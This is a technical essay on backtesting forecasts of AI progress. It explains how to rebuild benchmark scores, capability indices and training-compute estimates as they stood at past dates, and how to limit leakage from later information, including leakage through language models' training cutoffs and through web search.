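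A partial remedy is to repeat the entire selection at each past date, including the choice of indicator, instead of just refitting the winner. Yae and Luo (2023) make a similar argument about forecasts of stock returns. Early studies showed that returns are easier to predict in recessions, and researchers then built that into models they tested on the same history. A forecaster at the time would not have had enough evidence to choose such a model, so Yae and Luo would have the simulated forecaster consider all possible models and choose using only the evidence available by then. An analyst of AI progress could do this with a broad menu of indicators and a fixed rule for choosing among them, but she would still be writing the menu in 2026, with hindsight. If an indicator fails even with this advantage, she can reject it with some confidence. If it succeeds, the result still needs confirmation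 from a later episode.

### Indicators invented after the episode

Some indicators can't pass a real-time test for an early episode because nobody had thought of them yet, or nobody had measured them. METR first published its time horizon in March 2025, so nobody could have tracked it in 2023, even though a chart of it now starts in 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, gives GPT-2 a time horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 one of 110 minutes, with a doubling about every seven months in between.

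Older models failed at nearly all the longer tasks, so METR's researchers filled in the early part of that chart by creating 66 short tasks, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and could measure models from before 2023. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates. They also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. That is decent evidence that the long trend is real, but it doesn't show whether the trend would have given a warning in 2023.

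The idea of describing AI capabilities by how long a task takes a person is older than the measurements. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing it and cite similar concepts from Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. A forecaster could therefore have known the idea without having any data.

Selection makes the problem worse because researchers are more likely to publish and promote a new measure if its past values form a clean line. They also design the measure knowing which models people consider important. Similarly, in the crisis literature, none of the three models that Berg and Pattillo tested used the ratio of a country's short-term foreign debt to its reserves. After 1997, many economists treated that ratio as a main sign of vulnerability to panic. Berg and Pattillo tried modifications inspired by the crisis, including adding short-term debt to one model, but that model still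 did not produce useful forecasts.

An analyst can still use an indicator that was invented late if she is careful about what she claims. For the time horizon, she can treat everything before March 2025 as design data and start the test in that month, which leaves her less than two years of data to test on. She can also ask whether the time horizon rose before some later event, as long as she presents the answer as a finding about AI progress and not as a warning that anyone missed. If she wants to know what a forecaster could have seen in 2023, she needs a different indicator, built from numbers published by then.

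### Human judges who know the outcome

Many warning signs for AI are written descriptions rather than numbers. Such a description, called a *signpost*, states something to watch for, such as "AI agents can finish a week-long software project without help". Someone has to judge when it became true, and a team judging in 2026 already knows which early demonstrations led to further progress. The team may see a mixed result from early 2024 as the first sign of a breakthrough, though a judge at the time might have dismissed it.

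*Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, points out that investment firms don't backtest traders, because nobody can forget the Brexit vote and then say honestly what they would have done before it. Firms judge traders on the results they earn afterward.

Even a numerical definition leaves room for disagreement. When Berg and Pattillo applied the Kaminsky model's definition of a crisis, they failed to match 14 of the 76 crises its creators had listed, though differences in the raw data may explain some of these. Signposts in ordinary language leave far more room, so the plan should give the exact wording of each, an example that would count and one that would narrowly fail. Two people should then code each signpost independently, using only documents from before the forecast origin, and report how often they disagreed. They should code quiet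 periods as well as famous ones. The coders will still know what happened later, but these steps limit how much that knowledge can affect the result.

### Language models and their training cutoffs

A language model seems like a better judge because an analyst can choose one whose *training cutoff*, the date its training data end, is before the origin. If the cutoff is later than the origin, the model may have learned the outcome, which is a problem whether it codes signposts or makes the forecasts itself.

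Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before a given day.

Published cutoffs aren't fully reliable either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said it had no record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers couldn't prove leakage, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model might have guessed. Developers may also state the cutoff only for the main stage of training and add small amounts of newer data afterwards, or put recent facts in a chatbot's standing instructions.

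Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the origin, or using the model's release date as a strict limit, provided nobody has changed the model or its instructions since. For an origin of 1 June 2024, Meta's Llama 3 would qualify, because Meta released it in April 2024 and anyone can still run the original files, but it would be a much weaker judge than a current model. FutureSearch describes the same trade-off for forecasting. Current models allow backtests over the last few months, but going back a year or more requires an older generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality.

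The wording and selection of questions can leak outcomes even to a model with a clean training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the answer is being scored in 2025 can deduce that it is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers because they had resolved early. A signpost with a 2030 deadline has the same flaw if an analyst includes it in a 2026 test only because it has already come true. The analyst can avoid this by including only questions for which she could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

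### Searching the web as of a past date

A judge or forecaster usually needs to look things up, and searching is another way later information can leak in. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but Paleka and colleagues found that the restriction often fails. They searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Such failures happen when website owners update pages without changing the date, or when sidebars and comments show current news.

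The ranking of search results can reveal later events even if every page is authentic. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. Similarly, a search for early-2024 work on AI reasoning may put the papers that later became famous at the top. A filter that discards pages with later information would not catch this, because these pages contain none.

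FutureSearch avoids the problem by saving web pages in advance. When it writes a forecasting question, its software collects and stores 10,000 to 20,000 pages about the subject, and later forecasters search only that collection. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and a second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. This works well for any question that someone thought to ask at the time. To backtest on 2023 or 2024, an analyst has to rely on dated copies that others kept, and she should search them with a simple word-matching tool that was not trained on later data.

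### Measuring how much a language model's score has leaked

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing how well a model forecasts questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it had seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have seen an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern the check treats as leakage, probably because a model has more legitimate background knowledge about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones.

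Zhang and Stadie also proved that no amount of data from the backtest alone can separate leakage from this advantage. Even a small leak can matter a lot. Suppose that leaked information moves an honest forecast $p$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The remaining error is $(1-w)(p-y)$. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, the model's score improves by

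$$(p-y)^2\,\big[1-(1-w)^2\big]$$

If a forecast made without leakage gives 40% to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

The first factor in the formula is largest when the outcome was a surprise, and $w$ tends to be larger when the training data covered the outcome extensively. A famous jump in AI capabilities is likely to meet both conditions. A current language model asked to forecast from June 2024 would therefore be most misleading about the event the analyst in the first section wants to study.

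Zhang and Stadie measure leakage with information from outside the backtest. One method checks for a sudden drop in accuracy at a known cutoff, on the assumption that legitimate knowledge fades gradually. Another compares the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out leakage on the same questions. They trained pairs of models, planted leaks in one model of each pair, and confirmed that the methods work. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison, though their methods could have missed small effects.

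*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits the model's written reasons into separate claims and works out when the information in each one became available. A companion system, TimeSPEC, then builds its forecast only from claims that pass the date check. An analyst who has a language model code signposts could use the same procedure to see which later facts had entered its reasoning. The procedure can't catch a leak that the model never writes down, such as one that moves a probability from 30% to 60% without changing the stated reasons.

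## Rebuilding benchmark scores as they stood at a past date

After fixing her indicator in writing, the analyst needs the scores that a forecaster could have read on each past date. Benchmark tables rarely provide them, because most keep only one current score per model and overwrite it with each update. She needs a record of every published score that she can filter by date.

### What to record for each score

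Each published score gets a row with these fields:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the date the developer released the model
- the date of the test run
- the date someone published the score
- the version of the benchmark
- who ran the test, with what scaffold and computing budget
- the source

A correction gets a row of its own, with its own publication date and a note of which row it replaces. If $p_r$ is the publication date of row $r$, the vintage for origin $t$ is

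$$V_t = \{\, r : p_r \le t,\ \text{and no row published by } t \text{ replaces } r \,\}$$

To rebuild benchmark scores as they stood at a past date, an analyst includes only scores published by that date. She plots each score at the model's release date and uses the date the evaluation was run to spot backfill, meaning scores added later for older models. If the evaluator had already replaced a version of the benchmark by the past date, she leaves out the old version's scores or keeps them as a separate series.

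The exact model version matters. In the June 2024 example, the apparent jump in May probably came from a mix-up between two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. An early Epoch AI table, in which the newest model dates from September 2025, supports this explanation. It gives the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3, exactly the score that the misleading table listed under May.

A benchmark score also depends on who runs the evaluation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own run, well below what OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems (an earlier set had 180, while Epoch AI used 290).

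*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) provides a template for a record like this. The audit stops at 12 August 2026 and logs 144 dated events for 62 AI systems: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 other events, such as corrections, changes of method and findings that models had seen test questions in training. Every substantive quantitative event has a source and a grade for the strength of the evidence. The audit's most useful idea is to log changes to a test as separate events, since one change can affect dozens of scores. The table logs such changes for FrontierMath, using Epoch AI's changelogs, notices and dataset names.

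| Date | Event | What happened to existing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Private set of 290 problems for Tiers 1–3 | New series, separate from the earlier 180-problem set |
| 1 July 2025 | Private set of 48 problems for Tier 4 | New series |
| 13 November 2025 | Ten times more text allowed per problem (version 1.1.0) | Epoch AI reran a selection of recent, high-performing models |
| 23 January 2026 | Fixes to two Tier 4 problems (version 1.1.4) | Epoch AI regraded old answers to one problem, and reran the other only for models that had scored above 10% |
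| 11 May 2026 | Notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems | None yet |
| 12 June 2026 | Version 2 | New series, with later backfill for selected models |

Readers can also use the log to see which models a correction could affect. In January 2026, models that had scored 10% or less on Tier 4 could not gain from the rerun problem. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved both corrected problems, and each problem was worth about two points. The fixes were legitimate, but they raised the scores of only recent, strong models, which made progress look slightly faster.

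### Where old versions survive

Evaluators sometimes leave an old results page online. Epoch AI did this for the first version of FrontierMath, but the page includes the January 2026 fixes, so it shows that version in its final state. To see what a reader saw in December 2025, the analyst would need a copy from a web archive. Archived copies can also help date a score. If a score is absent from the 3 March copy but present in the 20 March copy, it was published between those dates, and the analyst should date it to 20 March. Other organizations' archives can also help. For example, an archived page from Our World in Data still describes the old 300-problem series.

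Code repositories keep earlier versions of their files with the date of each change. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to a public repository with the code for the ECI. However, if the repository was private at first, a file's date may be earlier than the date it became public.

Papers are useful because their tables don't change silently. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI and gives capability estimates for 17 notable models, fitted to 1,324 scores. Anyone can still read those estimates as they stood in late 2025. If a paper has several versions, the analyst should use the last one posted on or before the forecast origin.

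News reports are better sources for dates than for scores. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* records the score first reported for that model, which later refits may have changed. But AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* puts GPT-4 at around 110 to 120, while Epoch AI's table from the previous autumn gives the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 scores of 126 and 122. AIgazine may have read its values off a chart.

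When no old version survives, the analyst can look for the score in the developer's launch announcement or the evaluator's first post about it. If she finds nothing, the safest choice is to leave the value blank, as Croushore and Stark did with economic figures they couldn't date. Filling the gap with today's value would let later information into the backtest. If too many blanks would make the test impossible, she can run it with and without the doubtful values and report both results.

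Analysts should also save today's score tables. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists the benchmark version, evaluator and observation date for each score, and cites a data file on Epoch AI's website as its source. If Epoch AI replaces that file at the same address, the earlier version will be available only from saved copies.

### When the evaluator corrects the test

In 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. Reviewers had earlier rechecked a random sample of problems, and Epoch AI had reported errors in about 5%. A forecaster in 2025 would have allowed for that 5% error rate, so a backtest set in 2025 should do the same.

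All models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting scored about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one.

Digital Applied attributes most of this rise to the corrections, but they probably don't explain all of it. A score of 35.4% is 17 of the old version's 48 private problems, about 29 of which had no errors. If GPT-5.5 solved the 12 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI corrected at the same rate as those 29, it would score about 59% on the new version. Even if it solved all 12, it would reach only 71%. The rest of the rise could be due to luck, since the new score has a margin of error of about seven points, or to different setups in the two runs.

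The example plan in the previous section measured progress in doublings of the odds of success. By that measure, GPT-5.5 gained 2.3 doublings without any change to the model. A careless analyst could easily mistake this gain for a breakthrough.

For an origin before 12 June 2026, the analyst uses the old scores, errors included, and accepts the conclusions that people reasonably drew from them. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs by different models. Together, the runs had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that repeating them would never bring the total above 70%. The audit suggests that this apparent limit of the models was at least partly a limit of the test, but that information wasn't available in 2025.

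Outcomes are harder to handle. If she forecasts the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2026 as of 1 May that year, her forecast refers to the old version of the benchmark, but Epoch AI runs new models on the corrected one. Her plan needs a rule for this case, such as voiding the forecast or converting the new scores by a method stated in advance. Alternatively, she could forecast which developer will lead, since the correction affected rankings much less than scores.

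### When one new result changes every score

The ECI changes even when nobody corrects anything. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability near that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both in the index, have difficulties of about 145. Between ECI 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

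Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together. To see why this moves old models, solve the formula for capability, given an observed score $s$:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose an old model scored 20% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, which implies a capability of 126.1. Newer models then do well on other benchmarks but worse than expected on this one, so the fit raises the benchmark's difficulty to 143. The old model's score now implies a capability of 129.1, although nobody has retested it. The model's ECI also depends on its other scores, so it rises by less, about three-quarters of a point if the model has four equally informative scores.

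Scores on later benchmarks also feed directly into the estimates for old models. Epoch AI's data for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 include a score of 1% on OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems from December 2024. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Nobody in 2023 could have seen that lead on the index, although it may be a good description of what happened.

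#### Fixing the scale

The formula doesn't determine a scale by itself. As Ho and colleagues explain, adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does dividing them all by a constant and multiplying the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues solved this by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. The ECI fixes the values of two models instead. If $C$ is capability on the raw scale, then

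$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated raw capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. Putting GPT-4's estimate into the formula gives an ECI of 125.0, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's table.

Fixing the scores of the two anchor models still lets other models' scores change. If new results shrank the raw gap between the anchors by a tenth and changed nothing else, GPT-4 would fall from 125.0 to 124.4, and a model at 170 would rise to 174.4. The newest models move most because they are furthest from the anchors. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the choice of anchors.

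#### Refitting at each origin

An analyst who wants a real-time test has to rebuild the index for every origin:

1. Take only the benchmark scores in $V_t$.
2. Apply the same inclusion rule every time. Epoch AI currently requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.
3. Estimate every capability, difficulty and slope from scratch.
4. Fix the scale with two models that developers had released by the earliest origin and that have enough scores in every vintage.
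5. Make the forecast. For the outcome, fit the later vintage and fix its scale with the same two models.

A backtest with an origin of 1 June 2024 can't use the official anchor models, because both came out later. It could use GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B, which score 125.7 and 116.8 in Epoch AI's early table. But those scores are only about nine points apart, so a one-point error in the gap changes every other distance on the scale by about 11%, or almost three points for a model 25 points above GPT-4. A more stable option is to fit a line to the scores of all the models that appear in both vintages and use it to convert one scale to the other.

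Refitting takes a few seconds with Ho and colleagues' version, which uses ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large values. A backtest should use one version of the method at every forecast origin, because Epoch AI has changed both the statistics and how it handles models run at several settings. Its early table lists GPT-5 at medium and high settings as separate entries, but AIgazine reports that the index now takes each model's best result across settings.

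### Ratings that depend on the other models

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time. Only the difference matters, so a rating by itself has no fixed meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the point with a maths test: if your chance of outscoring someone goes from 50% to 73% to 88%, you haven't gained two equal units of mathematical ability.

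A site that keeps its average rating at 1,050 might have three models rated 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100. If a fourth model joins that is 150 points better than the best of them, the site has to lower all three old ratings by 50 points to keep the average, although those models are no worse. Tying the scale to one permanent model would prevent this. But ratings could still drift, because models don't beat each other in a perfectly consistent order, and a model that does well against weak rivals may do badly against new ones. Costa also points out that the prompts change over time. If users begin to ask harder questions, a model's chances against the same opponent can change.

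The analyst should therefore use a leaderboard saved at the origin, not today's ratings for old models. Her target should be a difference between models, such as a new model beating the current leader in 60% of votes, because a rating of 1,400 may mean something else a year later. Chatbot Arena ratings can't be added to the ECI without conversion, because Epoch AI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this as the reason for leaving out WebDev Arena, a similar leaderboard for web development.

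### Benchmarks that appeared later or dropped out

Ho and colleagues list release dates for 39 benchmarks, but only 19 of them existed on 1 June 2024, including VideoMME, which had come out the day before. Many of the others were already too easy to separate the best models. For example, GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in Epoch AI's data. An ECI-style index for June 2024 would therefore depend on a few informative benchmarks, and small errors in any of them could change it a lot.

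Running GPT-4 on newer tests to fill the gap would be wrong, even if the results described GPT-4 accurately, because a forecaster in 2024 had neither the tests nor a reason to think they would matter.

Benchmarks that people no longer use cause the opposite problem. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, which is sensible for tracking current models. But an analyst who starts from today's list will miss tests that looked important at the time and later proved flawed or were abandoned. She can recover them by listing every benchmark that several developers reported in launch announcements and technical reports during the year before each origin. She then applies the rule in her written plan to decide which ones to include and what to do when new scores stop arriving.

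The list can change quickly. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues announced that Epoch AI, which had added nine benchmarks the month before, had begun tracking 13 more, seven of which are used to calculate the ECI. A forecast made in June 2026 should not use those seven or the changes they caused in older models' scores.

### How many independent sources there are

A long record of scores can still rest on very few sources. Costa's log contains 71 quantitative events, including 62 benchmark results and four field experiments. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them, or 73%. Although 16 sources appear in the log, Costa calculates that it is as concentrated as a log drawn equally from 1.85 sources. (The calculation squares each source's share of the events, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total.)

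Costa chose the 62 systems for an analysis of training compute and capability, so they are not a random sample of AI models. The log includes METR's measurements for 26 systems at two success rates, 50% and 80%, which would account for all 52 events. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still very high. None of the 35 systems with openly available weights has a METR measurement.

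Because of this concentration, one change of method can alter most of the record in a single day, as METR's revision in January 2026 did. The concentration also makes agreement between indicators weaker evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the speed-up in 2024 appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizon but could come from a flaw they share, because people design benchmarks around the models of the time. The argument doesn't show that such a flaw exists, but an analyst should still avoid counting the two as independent confirmations.

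### Joining old and new versions

When an evaluator replaces a benchmark, it is tempting to join the two series by adding a constant to the old scores. Costa tests whether this is reasonable by fitting a line to models that have scores on both versions:

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = a + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}})$$

Here $g$ converts the scores to a chosen scale, such as logarithms. If $\beta = 1$, the new version shifted every model's score by the same amount on that scale, so adding a constant is enough to convert between versions. Any other value means the new version widened or narrowed the differences between models, which would also change the trend.

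Comparing seven models' scores on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon gave $\beta = 1.21$ on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that value, if one model's time horizon was 16 times another's under the old version, it would be about 28 times the other's under the new one. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 1.13 and 1.28. Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, which usually makes the estimate too low, so the true $\beta$ could be higher.

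The second test used six models to compare MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The value of $\beta$ depended on the scale, at 0.98 for log-odds, 1.31 for raw percentages and 1.98 for logarithms. An analyst who joins the two series by adding a constant will therefore get different past scores depending on the scale. Costa calls this a stress test because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning.

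A result near 1 is also weak evidence with so few models. The smallest stretch that either test had an 80% chance of detecting was about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would require 31 models for METR's revision and 23 for MMLU, though choosing models across the full range of old scores could reduce those numbers.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is further from that standard. Digital Applied gives scores on both versions for only two systems, and one of them, Google's AI co-mathematician, ran on the old version without the computing limits that applied to other models. Until someone runs a couple of dozen models on both versions, an analyst is safer ending the old series at its last score and giving the new one its own baseline.

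## Rebuilding training-compute estimates as they stood at a past date

Developers usually publish some benchmark scores when they release a model, but many publish nothing about its training compute. An analyst reconstructing the compute figures available on a past date therefore has to rely mostly on outsiders' estimates, some of which appeared months after the model.

### How outsiders estimate compute

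If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words and word fragments in its training data. A *dense* model uses every parameter on every token. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training compute is therefore about

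$$C \approx 6ND$$

For example, Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. For models that use only part of the network on each token, $N$ includes only the parameters in use.

Without those details, an outsider can start from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

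Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. OpenAI has not published these details for GPT-4, but according to a widely circulated leak from 2023, the company trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With 95 days and a utilization of 33%, the estimate is

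$$25{,}000 \times (95 \times 86{,}400) \times 3.12\times10^{14} \times 0.33 \approx 2.1\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 50% utilization it would be 3.2 × 10²⁵.

The two methods often give similar estimates when both can be used. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the estimates differ by about 7% for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and by about 40% for a much larger project that searched for good network designs.

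When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Using such estimates to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular, so Epoch AI advises against it. The estimates can also leak later information into a backtest if the reference models came out after the backtest date. Epoch AI inferred a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The reference models included Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen-2.5, which came out later, so a forecaster on 1 June 2024 could not have made that estimate.

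### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI grades its records by how far off they might be. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error equals 17 months of growth.

The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice that of GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

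Epoch AI also redefined the grades as 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. An analyst backtesting from 1 June 2024 therefore can't assume that a grade in the database on that date meant what it means now.

### What forecasters knew about GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the model's performance from smaller training runs, but outsiders could not use it to calculate the size of the full run. A figure was public by 13 July, when Matuschak's page of personal notes, *GPT-4* (2023), listed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gave a rounded 2 × 10²⁵ in May 2024 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ in a list from mid-2025.

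The estimate of GPT-4's training compute has hardly changed since it appeared, so the main error in a backtest would be using it too early. A backtest with a forecast origin of 1 May 2023 would list GPT-4 as a released model with no established compute estimate.

Forecasts made before a model's release also need dates. Tamay (2022) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* in January 2022. The question resolved in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The community forecast was fairly close, at 1.3 × 10²⁵, but users could update their forecasts after GPT-4 came out. To credit them with foresight in 2022, an analyst would need the community forecast from that year.

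GPT-5 is a harder case. Before its release, a commenter on the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* extended the trend from xAI's Grok-3 and estimated about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the same figure for a continuation of the earlier GPT trend, in which each generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

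On 26 September 2025, the month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers were uncertain. An analyst backtesting a forecast from October 2025 could therefore use GPT-4.5's compute as an upper limit for GPT-5's, but not as an estimate of it.

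The limit also depends on the figure for GPT-4.5, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That implies roughly 1.0 to 4.7 × 10²⁶, assuming a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and 33% utilization. The pre-release guess of 10²⁷ for GPT-5 was therefore at least 16 times too high by the older figure, but perhaps only twice too high by the top of the newer range.

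Estimates can also differ because people disagree about what counts as training compute. If a large model generates training data for a small one, an analyst could reasonably include or exclude the large model's compute. Epoch AI's database lists compute for *fine-tuning* (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column.

That choice mattered little while developers spent about 100 times as much compute on a model's initial training as on later training. It began to matter with the reasoning models of September 2024, which got their new abilities from the later training. For its spending analysis, Epoch AI assumed that this later training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. Total training compute would therefore have been a poor warning indicator for the jump in abilities that September, even if every developer had published it.

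### How the growth rate changed

In May 2018, OpenAI announced that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months since 2012. The announcement exists in more than one version. Archived copies carry the original date and give a doubling time of 3.4 months, but AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the figure as 3.5. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips. The first version used a doubling time of 18 months, which gives a 12-fold gain over the period, and the later version used two years, which gives a 7-fold gain.

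*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 for OpenAI's trend. In its data, training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010. The paper separates out a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues chose this group by intuition and justified the choice afterward with a statistical threshold.

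By May 2024, Epoch AI had increased the number of estimates from 98 to 333 and preferred to define frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020.

The last column of the table shows GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP extrapolated at each rate from its release in May 2020 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. For comparison, the accepted figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

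| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied compute for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI's 15 systems, from 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| February 2022 | All of Sevilla and colleagues' systems since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2022 | Their large-scale systems since late 2015 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI's top ten at release, from 2010 | 5.0 months | 5.3× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
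| November 2026 | Epoch AI's frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

A forecast made in June 2020 with OpenAI's published rate would have been 13 times too high. In early 2022, the forecast depended on which group of models the forecaster thought GPT-4 belonged to. The rate for all models gave an almost exact forecast, while the rate for large models, which may have seemed the more natural choice, gave one about seven times too low. The two most recent rates do well partly because their data include GPT-4.

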